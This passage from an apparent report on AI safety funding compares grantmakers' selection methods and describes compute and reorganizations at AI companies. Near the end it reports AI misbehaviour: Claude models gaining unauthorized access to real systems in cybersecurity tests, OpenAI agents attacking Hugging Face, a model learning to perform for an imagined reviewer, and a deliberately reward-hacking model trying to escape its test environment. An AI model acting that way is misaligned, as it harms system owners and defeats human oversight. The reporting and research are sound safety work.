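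Explaining publicly why support is ending could hurt the grantee more than leaving quietly. A public statement that an agenda has failed may drive away staff and donors just when the organization needs them, and the statement may be wrong. If Open Philanthropy had stopped funding MIRI in 2016 and published its assessment as the reason, it would have dismissed work that included logical induction, the result that persuaded it to increase its support a year later. MIRI could better withstand the criticism because Open Philanthropy also gave it $500,000 and a good chance of renewal.

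The 2016 review also suggests a less harmful way to share technical lessons. Open Philanthropy published anonymous reviews of three of MIRI's papers, showed MIRI staff its explanation before publishing it, and linked to MIRI's comments on the reviews. This let other researchers judge the criticisms and MIRI respond to them. A funder ending support over a failed agenda could do the same while keeping its opinions of the organization's management private. If it stopped funding because of staff time, strategy or reputation, one sentence naming the type of reason would usually be enough, since other researchers would have no research finding to learn from.

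## Using several funders and several selection methods in AI safety

An organization that loses its main funder can continue if another one judges its work differently. Suppose each of five funders would back a certain project with a probability of 20 percent. If they judge independently, the project finds at least one backer with a probability of

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

If all five funders judge alike, the chance is 20 percent, the same as with a single funder. Real funders fall somewhere between judging alike and judging independently. If they judged alike on half of all projects and independently on the rest, the chance would be 44 percent, which is between the chances with two and three independent funders.

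Funders who judge projects independently spread the same money over more projects. If five funders each back 20 out of 100 projects, they would all back the same 20 if they judged alike, but about 67 different projects between them if they judged independently. That helps small projects, which one funder can pay for alone. A project that needs money from three of the five funders would get it only 6 percent of the time if they judged independently, compared with 20 percent if they judged alike.

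### Harmful projects and the unilateralist's curse

Having more funders also makes it easier for a harmful project to get money, such as one that would speed up dangerous AI or discredit the people working on safety. If each funder can act alone, the project has to convince only the most optimistic one. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises even when every funder is careful and means well, because the funder who acts is likely to be the one who made the largest mistake.

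In the table, each funder is assumed to have a 20 percent chance of backing a useful project and a 5 percent chance of mistakenly backing a harmful one.

| What a project needs | Chance for a useful project | Chance for a harmful project |
|---|---|---|
| Approval from a sole funder | 20% | 5% |
| At least one of five independent funders | 67% | 23% |
| At least two of the five | 26% | 2% |
| At least three of the five | 6% | 0.1% |

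"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that people who could act alone should defer to the group. If funders followed this principle by requiring a majority, they would stop almost every harmful project in this example, but also 94 percent of the useful ones. Requiring two backers would stop more harmful projects and fewer useful ones than relying on a sole funder. However, a second backer adds little protection if both funders share the same blind spot.

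An adviser to donors who wants more large funders replies that there would probably be fewer than fifteen of them, that they could consult each other, and that a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a bad decision. The small number alone doesn't help much, because with fifteen independent funders, the harmful project in the example would still find a backer 54 percent of the time. The reply therefore depends mostly on funders consulting each other.

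Other funders' refusals alone are weak evidence that a proposal is harmful. Suppose one proposal in ten is harmful. A funder who likes a proposal should estimate a 2.7 percent chance that it is harmful, and raise that to 5.2 percent after learning that four others turned it down. The increase is small because these funders also turn down most useful projects. A specific reason for refusing, such as evidence that an experiment could help someone build a weapon, would be much more informative. But funders who read each other's opinions too early may start to judge alike, so they should record their own judgments before they share reasons.

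### How the S-process divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tries to preserve disagreement among the people who advise a single donor, Jaan Tallinn. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes its method, the S-process ("S" stands for simulation). Twelve evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, took part in 2025.

Each evaluator enters a curve for every applicant they assess, showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve starts at the value of the first dollar and falls to zero at the point where more money would be useless. The evaluators then discuss their judgments and revise their curves. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has them choose discussion topics by approval voting. Meanwhile, the donor enters similar curves for the evaluators, showing the value of letting each one direct another dollar.

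The software uses the donor's curves to give each evaluator a budget. The evaluators then in effect take turns, as Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has taken part in four SFF rounds, explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. On each turn, evaluator j gives the next dollar to the applicant i with the highest value of

vⱼᵢ(xᵢ),

where xᵢ is what applicant i has already received from everyone and vⱼᵢ is the evaluator's curve for that applicant. Once one evaluator has paid for an applicant's most useful work, the others value the next dollar less and tend to spend their money elsewhere.

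In this invented example, two evaluators, Ann and Ben, each have $200,000 and give it out $100,000 at a time. They assign separate values to an applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

| Applicant | Ann's values | Ben's values | Grant if they take turns | Grant if they average their values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory group | 10, 8, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Testing group | 7, 6, 5 | 7, 6, 5 | $0 | $300,000 |
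| Policy group | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 8, 1 | $200,000 | $0 |

Ann uses both her turns on the theory group and Ben uses both of his on the policy group, so the testing group, which they both like, gets nothing. If each had another $100,000, both would give it to the testing group. Averaging would have favoured the testing group from the start and left the policy group with nothing.

SFF says it designed the S-process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. In 2025 it recommended $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio, although at least two evaluators publicly disowned the recommendation. Evaluators can thus warn against a grant without blocking it. SFF also allocates some money by averaging all the evaluators' curves, which accounted for $3.6 million of the $34.3 million it recommended that year.

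SFF's twelve evaluators in 2025 were less independent than twelve funders would be, because the donor's curves determine how much each evaluator controls. The donor, Tallinn, can also adjust the final amounts and make grants that the process did not recommend. Six of the evaluators worked in a main track, three in a track on freedom and three in a track on fairness. SFF had expected the freedom and fairness tracks to recommend $2 million to $4 million each, but the freedom evaluators recommended $14.0 million and the fairness evaluators $1.8 million, so Tallinn probably trusted the freedom evaluators more.

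The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) guarantees a place in a round only to applicants who have first won a speculation grant, an early payment that any one of a group of trusted individuals can approve. SFF deducts this payment from any later recommendation. In 2025, seven organizations on the final list had already received more than the evaluators later recommended. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for example, had received $235,000, and the evaluators recommended $85,000. The early grants therefore pay for some work that the full process would have supported less, but applicants who can't persuade any of these individuals will rarely reach the evaluators.

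SFF planned to distribute $14 million to $28 million through the three tracks in 2026, but with help from Moskovitz's money it recommended $63 million at the end of September. It also arranged separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement to reach work that earlier rounds had seldom funded. Each had specialist evaluators and $2 million to $4 million. SFF expected to announce those rounds' results by the end of November.

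### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026 Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, which opens the S-process to many donors at once. Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join. Donors rank projects themselves or choose evaluators to follow. They see the applications and most evaluations before they commit money.

Donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose two donors have equal budgets, and one wants a project to get up to $100,000 while the other wants it to get up to $150,000. They each pay $50,000 towards the first $100,000, and the keener donor pays the remaining $50,000. This prevents them from accidentally funding the same work twice. But the less keen donor could claim no interest, save $50,000, and probably still see the project get its $150,000. Mowshowitz thinks people can game the process only in ways that others would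 notice.

Lightcone Commons has no vetoes, so it can guard against the unilateralist's curse only through argument. Evaluators can comment on one another's reasoning and hold recorded debates, but a donor who remains unconvinced can still fund the project.

Lightcone Commons plans a funding round every three months, with decisions about two months after each deadline. For faster decisions, donors can give chosen individuals a budget for direct grants. If one of these individuals gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 from the round refills that individual's budget. This lowers the cost of making quick grants, but it also rewards these individuals for predicting what the evaluators will like. Lightcone Commons tries to offset this by encouraging donors to give more to individuals whose earlier grants turned out well, and to reimburse part of any grant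 that narrowly missed approval.

Donors had tentatively offered about $24 million for the first round, including $10 million from Tallinn and about $5 million from Moskovitz. These two already provide much of the field's money, so the platform at first changed who advises donors more than who pays. However, Tallinn made his share conditional on others giving $10 million. By November, Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants and published a report on them.

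### Smaller grants and public money

Manifund gives some of its money through regranting, in which chosen individuals make grants on their own judgment. A project needs the support of only one of these regrantors, who is much like a reviewer with a golden ticket and a separate budget. Manifund can pay within days. In 2025 it made 234 grants worth about $6 million. It publishes all its grants, so others can at least criticize a bad choice.

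The Long-Term Future Fund filled a similar role through a small team that took open applications. EA Funds, which ran it, reports that the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million from 2017 until it closed in 2026. A new Transformative AI Fund, with full-time staff and about $1 million to start with, is replacing it. EA Funds argues that a quick first grant lets someone try an idea instead of taking a safer job, and that open applications bring in projects no funder would have thought to request. It expects most of the grants to achieve little and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest.

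Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funds academic research through calls for proposals. In 2025 it made 27 AI safety grants worth $10 million. Some public money comes through the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute created and oversees. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts the project's total at more than £27 million. The project covers subjects such as economics, cryptography and cognitive science, which should bring in researchers who would not approach a specialist AI safety donor. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money and says it has no influence on which proposals are selected.

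| Funder | Who chooses | Usual time to a decision | Size of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF | Evaluators whom the donor weights | Six to eight months per round | About $550,000 on average in the main 2026 round |
| Lightcone Commons | Donors, or evaluators they follow | Two months after the deadline | No set size |
| Manifund | Individual regrantors | Days | About $26,000 on average in 2025 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Fund's team | No figure | About $43,000 on average |
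| Transformative AI Fund | New full-time team | Aims to be quick, but has set no target | Usually under $150,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation, after a call | No figure | About $370,000 on average in 2025 |
| Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute | No figure | Usually £50,000 to £1 million |

### Whether they fund different work

SFF's 2025 list offers a rough test because it shows how much each track recommended for each applicant. Of its 88 entries, 33 had money from only one track, 46 from two and 9 from all three. In 51 entries, including those 33, one track supplied at least 90 percent of the total from the tracks. MIRI, for example, got $1,561,000 from the freedom evaluators and $46,000 from the main track, even though two of the main track's evaluators lead MIRI.

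The method makes the disagreement between tracks look stronger than it is. When one track funds an applicant, evaluators in the others have less reason to add money, however much they like the applicant. If the freedom evaluators had not funded MIRI, the main track's evaluators might have given it more. The evaluators' curves would be better evidence, and SFF allows evaluators to publish both the first and final versions. Comparing the two would show how independent the evaluators' judgments were at first and how much discussion brought them closer.

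Different funders also support some of the same organizations. SFF recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI and $289,000 for MATS in 2025, and Coefficient supported both. An organization may have good uses for both grants, so the overlap isn't necessarily wasteful. SFF also offers matching pledges to attract other donors. FAR.AI had to raise four dollars elsewhere for every dollar of a $719,000 pledge. But if a large grant from Coefficient counts towards that target, FAR.AI could receive SFF's money without attracting any new donor.

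A second funder's disagreement seems to have mattered more in some other cases. Open Philanthropy doubted MIRI's work on agent foundations, and MIRI later prioritized other work. SFF's 2025 list still includes $244,000 for a network of people working on agent foundations and $140,000 for a lab that studies rational agents. Together these grants equal about a tenth of Open Philanthropy's peak annual funding for MIRI, so this kind of research survived, but on a small scale.

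SFF's list also includes two organizations that had received exit grants from Open Philanthropy. SFF recommended $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation. The Center for AI Safety and its separate action fund together received or were due about $1.2 million. Open Philanthropy had granted the center more than $9 million in 2022 and 2023, so SFF could make up only part of the loss. Neither case shows that an agenda would have ended without SFF, because both organizations may have had other donors.

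In the clearest example, one donor's continued support kept a way of making grants going long enough for another donor to try it. Habryka started Lightspeed Grants to open the S-process to more donors. Tallinn paid for a round that recommended $9.6 million, but Open Philanthropy declined to support the project, and Habryka stopped most work on it partly for that reason. Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024 also affected Habryka's organization, Lightcone Infrastructure, for which SFF recommended $1.3 million in 2025. The following year, Lightcone launched Lightcone Commons, another attempt at the same idea, and Moskovitz offered money for the first round.

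### What variety costs

Every additional funder has to read applications, often the same ones that other funders read. In SFF's main 2026 round, each evaluator was supposed to spend about 30 hours on more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz has consistently spent longer, sometimes several times longer, and writes that the process "was clearly breaking down". Evaluators have to repeat some of each other's reading to form independent opinions, but he also complains that some procedures made them return to every application several times with little benefit.

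Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore subjects they don't know. This saves time, but an unusual application may then get only one reader, or none. Lightcone Commons also imports applications from Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund to save applicants time. Its *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* explains that people who apply to that fund also enter the standard round automatically.

The platform charges donors 3 percent and normally pays evaluators another 2 percent of the money they direct. On a $20 million round, that comes to as much as $1 million, including $400,000 for evaluators. Paying evaluators makes them easier to recruit, but it also gives them a reason to recommend what donors already like, which could reduce the disagreement the platform needs.

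Experienced grantmakers are scarce, and more than half of the full-time AI safety staff at the main funders work for Coefficient. New funders therefore often hire from existing ones. The head of the Transformative AI Fund previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, so his move gave applicants another place to apply but did not increase the total number of experienced grantmakers.

Some part-time evaluators also appear in several places. Three of the six people named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) served again in 2025. Two of the 2025 evaluators, Mowshowitz and Nate Soares of MIRI, were among the first seven people Lightcone Commons announced, as was MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. An applicant whom SFF rejects may therefore face the same evaluator again. If two of the five funders in the opening example relied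 on the same evaluator, the project's chance of finding a backer would fall from 67 to 59 percent.

Funders who disagree about research can still lose their money at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends heavily on AI. If five funders each had an independent 10 percent chance of having to stop giving, the chance of all five stopping would be 1 in 100,000. If there were instead a 10 percent chance of a fall in AI companies' value that would stop them all, every grantee would face a 10 percent chance of losing all five.

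## Compute, staff and reorganizations inside AI companies

AI companies also pay for safety research, but their own researchers don't apply for grants. They get salaries, computing power and access to the company's models from managers, who can move any of these to other work at short notice.

### What a team has in place of a grant

Computing power, or compute, can limit a safety team more than money does. Testing an idea on a large AI model takes many specialized chips, and other teams want the same chips to build products. According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, OpenAI managers reset compute budgets every quarter, and between resets a team could ask for extra "flex" capacity for a new project.

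| | Project grant | Safety team inside a company |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | A sum of money set at the award | Compute, posts and access to models |
| Length | Usually three to five years | No fixed term; at OpenAI, compute for a quarter at a time |
| Renewal | Outside scientists compare it with other applications | Managers weigh it against products and other research |
| Termination | Rare before the end of the term, but staff may then lose their jobs | Possible at any time, but staff often move to another team |

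Quarterly budgets make long projects that need a lot of compute risky. If managers have a 90 percent chance of renewing a team's compute each quarter, the team has a 66 percent chance of keeping it for a year and a 19 percent chance of keeping it for four years. The NIH, by comparison, almost always pays the next yearly instalment of a grant. But a company researcher whose experiment fails usually keeps the job, like the researcher in Manso's model. Company researchers can therefore try ideas that may fail if those ideas need little compute, but they have more reason to avoid ideas that need a lot of it for several years.

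A team's place in the reporting line matters because someone senior has to argue for its compute. Access to unreleased models also ties researchers to the company. A university scientist whose grant ends can take the project to another funder, but a company researcher has to resign and leave those models behind.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways for people to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a four-year deadline and named Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, as the team's leaders. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. To check that the system could be trusted, the team would use AI to help people evaluate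 other AI systems, search automatically for bad behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. A source told Kahn that nobody explained to the team how to calculate the 20 percent, so what looked like a large, long grant could have meant 20 percent a year, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year. The table shows what share of the company's compute the team would get under each reading, assuming the chips secured by July 2023 supplied 100 units a year and the company's total then doubled every year.

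| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise without ever giving the work much more than 2 percent of its compute. It had also promised the compute to the problem rather than to the team, and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted other teams' work toward the promise.

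Kahn's six sources said the team never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for flex capacity. The New Yorker later reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team got about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. The last reading of the promise allows so small a share in the first year, so that figure alone doesn't prove that OpenAI broke it. But OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, after ten months, so it never reached the year when most of the compute might have come.

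Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment, but Leike wrote publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, fired chief executive Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only leader with enough influence to get it compute. The sixth source said the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts could be true if the team already had low priority for compute and its priority fell further after it lost Sutskever.

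None of these accounts gives poor research results as the reason for refusing compute. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but according to one source the team lacked the compute for its more ambitious ideas. A team without enough compute has trouble producing the results that would justify a larger budget. Dataconomy reports that the teams making OpenAI's image and video generators later had limited resources too, and that the company wound down several projects unrelated to language. The shortage is therefore better evidence that safety research lost a competition for chips than that managers had judged the agenda a failure.

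### Where the people and the work went

OpenAI reassigned the Superalignment team's roughly 25 remaining members within the company. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would merge the team into its broader research. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, grants that critics had good reason to doubt the new structure would give safety enough priority. Such a merger can help safety researchers test methods on new models earlier, but it can also leave them doing whatever the people building those models need most.

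Whether a research agenda survives the closing of its team depends partly on what the researchers do next. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike's criticism by saying that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. According to Kahn, their approach emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical ways to make future models safe. Staff could therefore remain safety researchers while OpenAI did less of the work Superalignment had been set up to do.

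Some of the expertise went to competitors. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026). In August 2024, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people) had left. An agenda can continue at another company after losing support at the first. Tracking later papers by the 25 reassigned researchers and by the people who left would show how much of the original work continued and where.

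A team's name can also be a poor guide to its work. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AI benefit everyone. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* nonetheless treats the team as the apparent successor to Superalignment. When OpenAI closed the team in early 2026, it moved all seven employees to other teams. The closure is therefore weak evidence of how much technical alignment research the company was doing.

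OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes. The team's former head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had moved to healthcare work, and OpenAI had put all safety governance under a committee called the Safety Advisory Group, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations under one vice-president, Mia Glaese, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

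The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down the Preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) points out that both sides agree that separate senior researchers are responsible for subjects such as biological risks and cyberattacks. OpenAI says these researchers all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. OpenAI therefore seems to have continued assessing dangerous abilities, whether or not the people doing it still form a team. The risk is that each specialist will defend their own subject while nobody below Jain compares the dangers or argues for a shared budget.

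The possible closure came weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the timing alone does not show that the attack contributed to it. Constantin reports that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a public sale of shares, which would make business needs the reason.

Frequent leadership changes can disrupt research even when the work continues. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four safety, ethics or mission leaders who had recently left, including Heidecke and Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group. ARPA-E's projects keep their money when a manager leaves, but a safety team with a quarterly compute budget could lose its compute if its new manager prefers other work.

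### Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders

A research team can also change its own agenda because of disappointing results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studies what happens inside AI models, which represent text as long lists of numbers called activations. In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind listed the team's two main goals as building sparse autoencoders for larger models and studying how they work. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to rewrite an activation x as

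x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … ,

where each d is a fixed pattern of numbers and each f is how strongly that pattern is present. Training makes the sum close to x while keeping most of the f's at zero. Researchers hoped that each pattern would match a concept people could recognize, such as danger or deception.

Nobody has a list of a real model's true concepts to check a sparse autoencoder's patterns against. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team therefore tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, reasoning that a method that would one day make models understandable should already do so. They chose the task of detecting prompts in which a user wants help causing harm.

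For comparison they used a linear probe, a much simpler method that learns a weight for each number in the activation from labelled examples and uses the weighted sum as a score. They trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. The test prompts included new kinds of jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to answer harmful requests) that were not in the training data, and harmless requests about alarming text, such as asking for synonyms of its key words. The team expected sparse autoencoders to do better on these unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that relies on a few clear concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

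Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from the unfamiliar set, the linear probe scored the harmful one higher more than 99.9 percent of the time. A detector using only one of the autoencoder's patterns could not fit the training data. One using about 20 patterns did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations scored about 0.002 lower on the same measure for familiar prompts and 0.04 to 0.05 lower for unfamiliar ones, apparently because the reconstruction had lost information needed for detection.

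The autoencoders did help the researchers notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a detector could have succeeded by looking for question marks. The researchers corrected this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

Smith and colleagues did not think this test alone justified changing direction. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder could fail. But other tests had also gone badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match several apparent successes of sparse autoencoders. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, researchers on that project wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results disappeared whenever they found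 a strong method to compare them with. The Smith and Kantamneni studies share two authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, so they are not fully independent.

The DeepMind team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. It kept the method as a tool and said it might resume that research if someone found an important, workable direction or fixed some of the main problems. It planned to compare versions of a model to see what training had changed, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering. Later evidence supports its doubts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and they recovered only 9 percent of those features.

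This is the clearest case here of evidence changing an agenda. The researchers said beforehand what a good method should achieve, published figures that others could check, and kept their team when they moved to new questions. Product needs may also have mattered, since the team noted that linear probes could monitor AI models for unsafe behaviour with little compute, though that was itself one of the test's findings. Such a test can be unfair to a method that takes longer to develop, but the team reduced that risk by leaving the method open to others and explaining which problems they would need to solve.

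### Anthropic's reassignments in spring 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers also moved from training new models to helping with security and safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. The post followed a summer of security incidents, but the reassignments had begun earlier, as part of a company-wide effort that started in early April.

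Anthropic's stated reason was that its exposure to attacks was growing faster than its defences. Its new model, Mythos, was valuable enough that skilled attackers would want to steal it, and staff were using so many AI agents that older ways of controlling access no longer worked. The company was responding to a forecast and to changes its security team could already see, not to a public scandal. However, only Anthropic's own account is available, and a company has reason to stress that it acted before it was forced to.

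Anthropic set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its former work, and most teams had met them by early summer. Criteria like these avoid one weakness of a fixed term, which can end before the job is done. But the company also judged whether the teams had met the criteria. It said the effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary, though it did not say which research projects had to wait.

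In April, prompted by problems in its own training, Anthropic also stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. These are practice tasks in which a model earns rewards for success, and a badly designed task can teach it to cheat. In February the company had undone three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model learned to perform for an imagined reviewer. By spring, staff were creating tasks faster than they could check them, and some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalized the model's written reasoning, which may teach it to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks it was using and reinstated those tasks only after fixing them.

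### After the July incidents

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Rep. Casar's office points out in a letter to the company that the first incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and acknowledges that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review. It also acknowledges that its spring security work had missed tests run by outside organizations.

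After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks. It also built software that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment. These changes followed a shock that came partly from another company. In April, a researcher who warned about outside tests might have struggled to get staff to work on the problem, but by August the company had paused testing to fix it.

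Most of this work applied known methods, such as isolating computers and monitoring what models do, so it involved little exploration. Anthropic studied a less familiar question in one experiment, deliberately training a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating and then placing it in simulations based partly on that summer's incidents. The model tried to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much. The incidents had given researchers a specific behaviour to reproduce, though Anthropic had studied cheating in training long before they occurred.

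OpenAI also changed its priorities in August. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend monitoring. It attributed the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's statement doesn't show whether the shock of the attack or the test result would have been enough on its own.

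Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to compute use. OpenAI promised Superalignment a similar figure in 2023, but that compute was meant for research on models that did not yet exist. Monitoring is an ongoing part of using present models, and the compute it needs grows with their use. Managers can defend monitoring more easily than long-term research, because without monitoring they might have to stop work on a product.

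### What outsiders cannot see

Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, and a single total could hide a shift away from research. Suppose a company uses 18 percent of its compute for monitoring and 2 percent for safety research, and reports that 20 percent goes to safety. If monitoring rises to 21 percent the next year and research falls to 1 percent, the reported share rises to 22 percent even though the share for research has halved.

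Some companies publish goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, for example, sets goals in security, safeguards, alignment and policy, many of which require departments to work together. Outsiders can later ask whether the company met a goal, but they can't tell from the goal how many people worked on it or which projects lost staff.

Refused requests would be especially informative. A grant agency can count the applications it rejects, but outsiders know about Superalignment's refused requests only because employees spoke anonymously to reporters. Some of Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or shares they had earned. Under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, former employees could lose those shares if they criticized the company. Altman said he had not known about that term and that OpenAI was changing it. While the term was in force, former employees' silence was weak evidence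 that they were satisfied.

A company could publish how much compute it gave to monitoring, to testing current models and to longer-term safety research, and what share of compute requests it refused in each category. It could delay publication by perhaps a year to protect its plans. Staff numbers for the same categories would show whether people from a closed team had kept working on its agenda. Published papers are a partial substitute, but they appear months after the work and leave out experiments that never got compute.
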